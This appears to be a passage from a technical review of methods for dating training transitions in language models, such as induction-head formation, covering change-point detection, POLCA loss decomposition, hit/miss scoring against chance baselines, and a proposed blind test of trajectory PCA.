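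The team's experiments with synthetic arithmetic are more convincing, because the problems have ten known levels of difficulty. The model learned the levels from easiest to hardest. In a second run with a different mix of levels, the order in which the model learned individual problems had a correlation of 0.87 with the order in the first run. The order was less reliable for problems that the models learned late.

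Wang and colleagues also found that tokens which need more than 256 tokens of context tend to be learned later than those which need only a few. The first group includes tokens predicted by copying over long distances, but also any others that depend on distant text, so the result does not isolate induction. They have published the loss curves of one million tokens, which a reader could use to test for copying and to build the random comparison without training a model.

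### Change points in groups of tokens

Averaging over a group of tokens chosen in advance removes much of the noise in single-token curves. A program can then search the average for a *change point*, a training step where the curve's behaviour shifts. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) does this for grammar. It measures how much less probability a model assigns to ungrammatical sentences than to grammatical ones at a series of checkpoints, and applies change-point methods, including CUSUM, to the gap. The paper deals with whole sentences and not copying, but the same procedure would work on the losses of repeated tokens.

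In its basic form, CUSUM adds up each value's deviation from the overall mean and places the change where the running total is furthest from zero. If the gap grows by the same amount at every checkpoint, that point is exactly halfway through the list, although the growth did not change there. PCA of a random walk produces the same false midpoint. To expose the error, the comparison has to include smooth curves with no change point. Shuffled checkpoints alone would not expose it, because shuffling destroys the steady growth and makes the original order look highly significant.

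A suitable group of tokens can reveal that a model is copying if copying gives the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows Pythia 160M on prompts with two names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". Accuracy falls below chance and later recovers, while the average loss on ordinary text falls at every checkpoint measured, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.80 at step 5,000.

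The paper's title suggests that copying is the cause. A model that has learned to copy names, but not yet to suppress the one that occurs twice, would make this mistake. The timing fits, since induction heads form in Pythia at about step 1,000. This change in open checkpoints can't be seen in the average loss, but finding it required choosing the right prompts in advance.

### Splitting one token's loss into parts

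Even a single token's curve can hide changes, if one skill lowers its loss while another raises it or if several skills improve it at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide each token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved. Their method, POLCA, works like this:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in parameter space along which the loss surface curves most, leaving out directions found earlier.
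2. Between neighbouring checkpoints, measure how far the parameters moved along each direction, and multiply this by the slope of the token's loss in that direction. A small correction accounts for curvature.
3. Add up the results over training. This gives every token one curve per direction, its *projected loss*.
4. For each direction, discard the tokens whose projected loss rose overall, and cluster the remaining curves with an algorithm that can leave outliers unassigned.

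Suppose the parameters move by 0.3 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and a token's loss has slopes of −2 and +1 in those directions. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.5, so the ordinary loss curve falls by only 0.1. A token can also belong to different clusters for different directions, so it need not represent only one skill.

The first test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The known skills corresponded to the position of each output digit and whether the addition carried a 1 into it. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated tokens by digit position but not by whether there was a carry. The table gives the highest share of carry tokens in any cluster and the share of clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", which is a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss is already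 flat.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.51 | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 0.79 | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.90 | 3% |
| POLCA with directions from shuffled checkpoints | 0.86 | 30% |
| POLCA | 0.97 | 36% |

With random digits, addition carries into the tens place 45 per cent of the time and into the hundreds place 49.5 per cent, so a share of 0.51 is close to chance. Chance does not explain the 0.97, even after a search through many clusters, because each cluster has at least 150 tokens and random groups of that size would rarely exceed 0.65. But choosing the best cluster required the carry labels, and someone without them would have had to recognise carrying from the examples.

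The rows with random directions and shuffled checkpoints are useful controls, but they change only the directions, not the loss curves. Random directions recover the carrying skill almost as well as the chosen ones, although the best cluster contains fewer of the carry tokens. Most of the benefit for this skill therefore seems to come from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used. The choice of direction matters much more for late breakthroughs.

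Those breakthroughs need a stricter test. The paper dates one at the step t where

[f(t + 100) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − 100)]

is largest, with f as the projected loss. Every curve has such a step, including a random walk, where it comes on average about halfway through training. A cluster of random walks in this 10,000-step run would therefore count as a hidden breakthrough. (Taken literally, the formula also marks the end of a drop in loss, not the start.) The low figure for random directions shows that the measure doesn't trigger everywhere. However, the loss also tends to oscillate along directions of high curvature, as Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge, and filtering out directions with no overall improvement removes only part of that noise.

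The second test used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. The team clustered the curves of 12,600 tokens. Ordinary loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that the tokenizer had split, and showed breakthroughs only very early in training. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the curves for noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to those for similar phrases in lists, and an average hides such changes because they cancel out.

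None of the English clusters the paper describes is about copying. The model may well have learned to copy, since Aoyama's formula predicts that copying emerges after about 50 million tokens at this batch and context size, or roughly step 6,100. This estimate is rough because the model is slightly smaller than those used to derive the formula and was trained at a very low learning rate.

The labels could not have identified copying, because the automatic step uses only the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. Copying depends on whether the same sequence occurred earlier, perhaps hundreds of tokens back. The filter that Michaud's team used to remove copying tokens could label them instead. If one of the existing clusters consists mostly of tokens that this filter would remove, and the cluster's projected loss drops when prefix-matching scores rise, then POLCA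 has found induction without anyone specifying it in advance.

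## Counting hits, misses and false alarms

We need a rule for deciding whether a method has found induction. The comparisons so far relied on judgement, such as that a form at step 7,000 seemed close to a boundary at step 6,500, or that a trajectory seemed to turn within a window. Statisticians have standard scores for methods that detect abrupt changes in time series, and the same scores work for training runs.

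### The standard scores

A detector gives a list of marks, and an independent source gives a list of true change points. Someone also has to choose a margin M, the largest distance at which a mark still counts as correct. Then:

- a *hit* is a true change point with a mark within M of it;
- a *miss* is a true change point without such a mark;
- a *false alarm* is a mark that matches no true change point.

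*Precision* (P) is the number of hits divided by the number of marks. *Recall* (R) is the number of hits divided by the number of true change points. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a detector hits both of two true change points but also marks a third point elsewhere, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. A detector that marks every checkpoint has perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 is low.

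Van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, add that each mark may count for only one change point, and vice versa, so that a detector can't collect several hits by scattering marks around a single event. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) says the margin should also be smaller than the shortest gap between true change points. These scores are still in use, for example in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026).

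A score means little without a baseline. Van den Burg and Williams tested 13 algorithms on 37 real series and compared them with a baseline that never marks a change. With default settings, no algorithm did significantly better than this baseline. On series with a single variable, the best average F1 was 0.70, against 0.65 for the baseline. The baseline did well partly because most series had few change points, but many algorithms also raised a lot of false alarms. When they picked the best settings for each series in hindsight, the top score rose to 0.89.

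That last result matters for essential dynamics, which depends on a smoothing width, a checkpoint spacing and a judgement about which circles stand out. Adjusting such settings while looking at known dates can make a poor detector look like a good one. Van den Burg and Williams also criticise papers that run a detector on real data and then argue that its marks correspond to known events, and most of the evidence for forms comes from this approach.

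### Which date is the right one

Induction heads take thousands of steps to form, so whether a mark counts as a hit or a false alarm can depend on how their formation is dated. In Hoogland's language run, the prefix-matching scores rise between about steps 8,500 and 17,000. The table compares possible targets with the two forms, which are at steps 7,000 and 17,700.

| Target | Step | Nearest form |
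|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads begin to develop | 6,500 | 500 steps late |
| Prefix-matching scores begin to rise | 8,500 | 1,500 steps early |
| Middle of the rise | 12,750 | 4,950 steps late |
| End of the rise | 17,000 | 700 steps late |

With a margin of 700 steps, essential dynamics finds the end of induction-head formation but misses its onset and middle. The end is a reasonable target because the theory predicts that forms come at the end of a stage. But it has to be the target in every run, not only in those where it fits.

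*CHASM* (2026), a paper on detecting changes as data arrive, uses a stricter rule for series with one true change. Only the first mark counts, and it is a false alarm if it comes too early and a miss if it comes too late. The early and late margins can differ. With both margins at 700 steps, the form at step 7,000 would be a false alarm whether the true change is taken to be the onset, the middle or the end of the rise, which shows how much the verdict depends on the scoring. The rule suits someone who must act on the first alarm, but it is harsh on a method that examines a finished run.

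The choice of target also matters when comparing models, because two models can have the same onset but different midpoints. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish "shifting", a change in when the prefix-matching score starts to rise, from "slanting", a change in how steeply it rises. They found that more repetition in the training text made the rise steeper without significantly moving its start.

### Linear and logarithmic time

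The steepest point of a curve depends on the time axis, because a logarithmic axis makes the same rise per step look steeper later in training. Suppose a score follows a symmetrical S-curve that is 10 per cent complete at step 8,500 and 90 per cent complete at step 17,000. It rises fastest at step 12,750 on a linear axis and at about step 13,300 on a logarithmic one, so changing the axis moves the date assigned to the rise by more than 500 steps.

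Margins counted in checkpoints have a similar problem, because checkpoints can be unevenly spaced. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, the first three saved checkpoints are at steps 100, 350 and 1,250, and later ones are sparser. A margin of one checkpoint is 250 steps between the first and second checkpoints, but 900 steps between the second and third.

A useful check is whether a boundary appears on both linear and logarithmic axes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sharp changes in two statistics at the same point on a linear axis, and concludes that logarithmic rescaling did not create them. The check rules out that artefact, but not a change in the training schedule, which would also be visible on a linear axis.

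### Scoring the language run

The calculation below uses only the dates published in Hoogland's paper, but does not itself come from the paper. The true change points are the four boundaries from the local learning coefficient (LLC), at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and the marks are the two forms.

With a margin of 700 steps, both forms are hits, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. At 600 steps, the second form becomes a false alarm and F1 drops to 0.33. At 400 steps, F1 is zero.

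Van den Burg and Williams also use a *covering* score, which compares the stages between boundaries and needs no margin. For each true stage, one finds the detected stage that overlaps it best and divides the number of steps they share by the number that at least one of them covers. The score is the average of these ratios, weighted by the length of the true stages. The forms score 0.88, compared with 0.48 for no marks. But a single mark at step 17,000 would score 0.79, because the last stage takes up two thirds of the run. A high covering score is therefore weak evidence that the early stages were located correctly.

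Some marks placed at random would also fall near a boundary, so the forms should be compared with chance. The bands of 700 steps on either side of the four boundaries do not overlap, so they cover 4 × 1,400 = 5,600 steps. A mark placed uniformly at random would land in a band 11 per cent of the time over the whole run, or 28 per cent over the first 20,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis, each band's width is the natural logarithm of its last step divided by its first. The four widths add up to 2.54, out of 6.21 for the range from step 100 to step 50,000, so a mark placed uniformly on that axis would land in a band 41 per cent of the time.

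| Where the random marks can fall | Chance that one mark hits | Chance that both hit | Chance that both hit different boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 50,000 steps | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Evenly over the first 20,000 steps | 28% | 8% | 6% |
| Evenly in logarithmic time from step 100 | 41% | 17% | 5% |

The last column applies the rule against double counting. The rule makes the largest difference in logarithmic time, where the band around step 900 runs from 200 to 1,600 and alone covers a third of the axis. A fixed margin in steps therefore makes little sense there. A margin proportional to the step number has to be 7.7 per cent to include both forms. The bands then cover 9.9 per cent of logarithmic time, and both marks fall inside them about 1 per cent of the time.

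The middle row is probably the fairest, since Hoogland and colleagues did not analyse forms in the last stage, which takes up most of the run, so no mark could have come from there. A chance of 6 to 8 per cent makes the match between the two methods suggestive, but it would not persuade a sceptic.

Even that figure may be too favourable, because 700 steps is the larger of the two distances between a form and its boundary, not a tolerance chosen in advance. With a preset tolerance of 1,000 steps, two random marks in the first 20,000 steps would both hit 16 per cent of the time. The LLC boundaries are also estimates. If the last one moved by up to 500 steps either way, its distance from the second form could be anywhere from 200 to 1,200 steps.

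Uniformly random marks are also too weak a baseline. Models change fastest early in training, so two unrelated measurements may both have most of their features there. The bends that PCA produces from a random walk fall in predictable places too. Marks from simulated random walks would give a better estimate of chance agreement.

The regression run is a rough check on the 700-step margin, because nobody fitted the margin to that run. None of its four forms is within 700 steps of an LLC boundary. The run is ten times as long, so a margin of 7,000 steps may be fairer, and two of the four forms then count as hits. At that margin, four marks placed at random anywhere in the run would score at least two hits about 5 per cent of the time. With the 7.7 per cent margin, there are again no hits. The only other run with published forms therefore does not show the close agreement found in the language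 run, unless the margin grows with the length of training.

### Simpler detectors

A complicated method should do better than simple ones or find something they cannot. For the comparison to be fair, the methods must need the same amount of prior knowledge.

| Detector | What one has to know beforehand | Main weakness for dating induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bump in the average loss | Nothing | Models without induction heads can have one |
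| Similarity of activations between checkpoints | Which layer to compare | Responds to any change in the layer |
| Turns in a PCA trajectory | Which kinds of text to sample | Random walks turn too |
| Plateaus in the LLC | Nothing about the skill | Expensive, and does not identify the change |
| Slope of the in-context learning score | That the model will learn to use context | Responds to any mechanism that uses context |
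| Prefix-matching score | The mechanism itself | Cannot find anything else |

The prefix-matching score is the obvious choice for dating induction heads, because it measures the behaviour that defines them and takes little compute. It also supplies the reference date, so it cannot be compared with the other detectors on the same test. The next choice is the slope of the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues used it to choose their window, and someone could apply it without knowing how induction heads work.

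Hoogland and colleagues fairly point out, in defence of essential dynamics and the LLC, that a targeted score is easy to choose once somebody knows that a stage exists and roughly what happens in it, while their methods are meant to discover stages. Trajectory PCA is therefore better compared with the bump in the loss, which needs no prior knowledge, takes no extra computation and first drew Olah's attention to the transition. In the language run, the bump follows the stage that ends at step 8,500. The paper gives no exact step for it, but it may well be closer to the onset of induction than either form is.

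The bump can also be a false alarm, since Hoogland's one-layer model has a bump but never forms induction heads. Nobody has counted how often each detector is wrong on the same set of models, so it is unclear whether trajectory PCA is better than looking at the loss curve.

Comparing activations is another option. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looked for transitions in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model using its accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of its middle-layer activations at different checkpoints. The transition it found runs from 128 million to 4 billion tokens. Induction heads form within that interval, but it spans a 31-fold increase in tokens, so many other events would fit too. One is the emergence of heads that follow grammatical relations, after which grammatical ability improves abruptly, as Aoyama and Wilcox note. A mark in this interval could therefore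 correspond to either transition.

Even a standard algorithm needs a target. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT, a widely used change-point method, to an index calculated from probes of Pythia 410M's layers. PELT placed a change at step 256, where the average of the index rose from 40 to 66. The paper puts the formation of induction heads at about step 2,000, and other work puts it at about step 1,000. If the target is the formation of induction heads, the change at step 256 is a false alarm by either estimate, though it may mark some other event.

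Step 256 is also the tenth of the 19 checkpoints used, the middle of the list. Like CUSUM, an algorithm that looks for a shift in the average would split a steady trend in the middle. The index rises sharply at that checkpoint, though, so the change may be real. Running PELT on smooth curves with the same 19 checkpoints would show how often it marks the middle when there is no abrupt change.

### A fair test

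A proper test of trajectory PCA would use new runs, with every choice fixed before anyone looks at them:

1. *Train models that can and cannot form induction heads.* The main group has two layers and ordinary contexts. One control group has a single layer, and another has two layers but contexts of at most 16 tokens, too short for the heads to form. Each group needs several random seeds.
2. *Fix the reference date.* Aoyama's rule, which takes the first breakpoint in the prefix-matching curve, is suitable. The spread of this date between seeds can set the margin.
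3. *Fix the detector.* Choose the tokens, the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing width and an exact rule for what counts as a mark, using separate practice runs.
4. *Add random-walk surrogates.* These are the fairer null model suggested earlier, with the checkpoint spacing and step lengths of a real run but random directions.
5. *Change the schedule on purpose.* In some runs, cut the learning rate or the weight decay at a randomly chosen step.
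6. *Date the curves blind.* Whoever places the marks should not see step numbers, stage colours or the type of model.
7. *Count hits, misses and false alarms in each group,* then repeat the analysis with half and double the smoothing width.

Van den Burg and Williams set a good precedent for dating changes blind. They had five people mark the changes in each series on plots without names, dates or values. They also hid five simulated series among the real ones, four with a known change and one with none. All five annotators correctly marked no change in the last one. People can therefore recognise when nothing has changed, at least in a simple series, but a smooth PCA curve with a clear bend would be a harder test.

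Several seeds are necessary, but they cannot show that a turn is genuine. A random walk bends at the same place every time, so an artefact would repeat across seeds as reliably as a real transition. Control groups distinguish the two. If the detector marks the window in all three two-layer runs and in none of three one-layer runs, the probability of this split by chance is 1 in 20. With five runs of each kind, it is 1 in 252.

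If the aim is to find new skills, a mark at a deliberate schedule change is a false alarm, so the runs with these changes would show how readily the method produces false alarms of this kind. Because the exact step of each change is known, the distance between the change and the mark would also show how far smoothing shifts the mark.

Batch size provides another strong check, because changing it shifts when induction heads form by a known amount. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama's formula predicts that they form after about 46 million tokens if each update uses 16 sequences, and after about 407 million if it uses 512. If both models train on a billion tokens, with checkpoints at the same token counts, a turn that reflects induction should appear after almost nine times as many tokens in the second run, while one produced by PCA should stay at roughly the same place unless the larger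 batch also changes how quickly the model slows down.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run such a test. Aoyama's team had most of what it needs, including a fixed dating rule, three seeds for some settings, and models in which the heads never form, but they did not apply PCA to the losses. The test would take little compute. Hoogland's language model took about 6 GPU hours to train, so five two-layer and five one-layer models of that size would take about 60, less than a third of the GPU time used to estimate the LLC for a single run.
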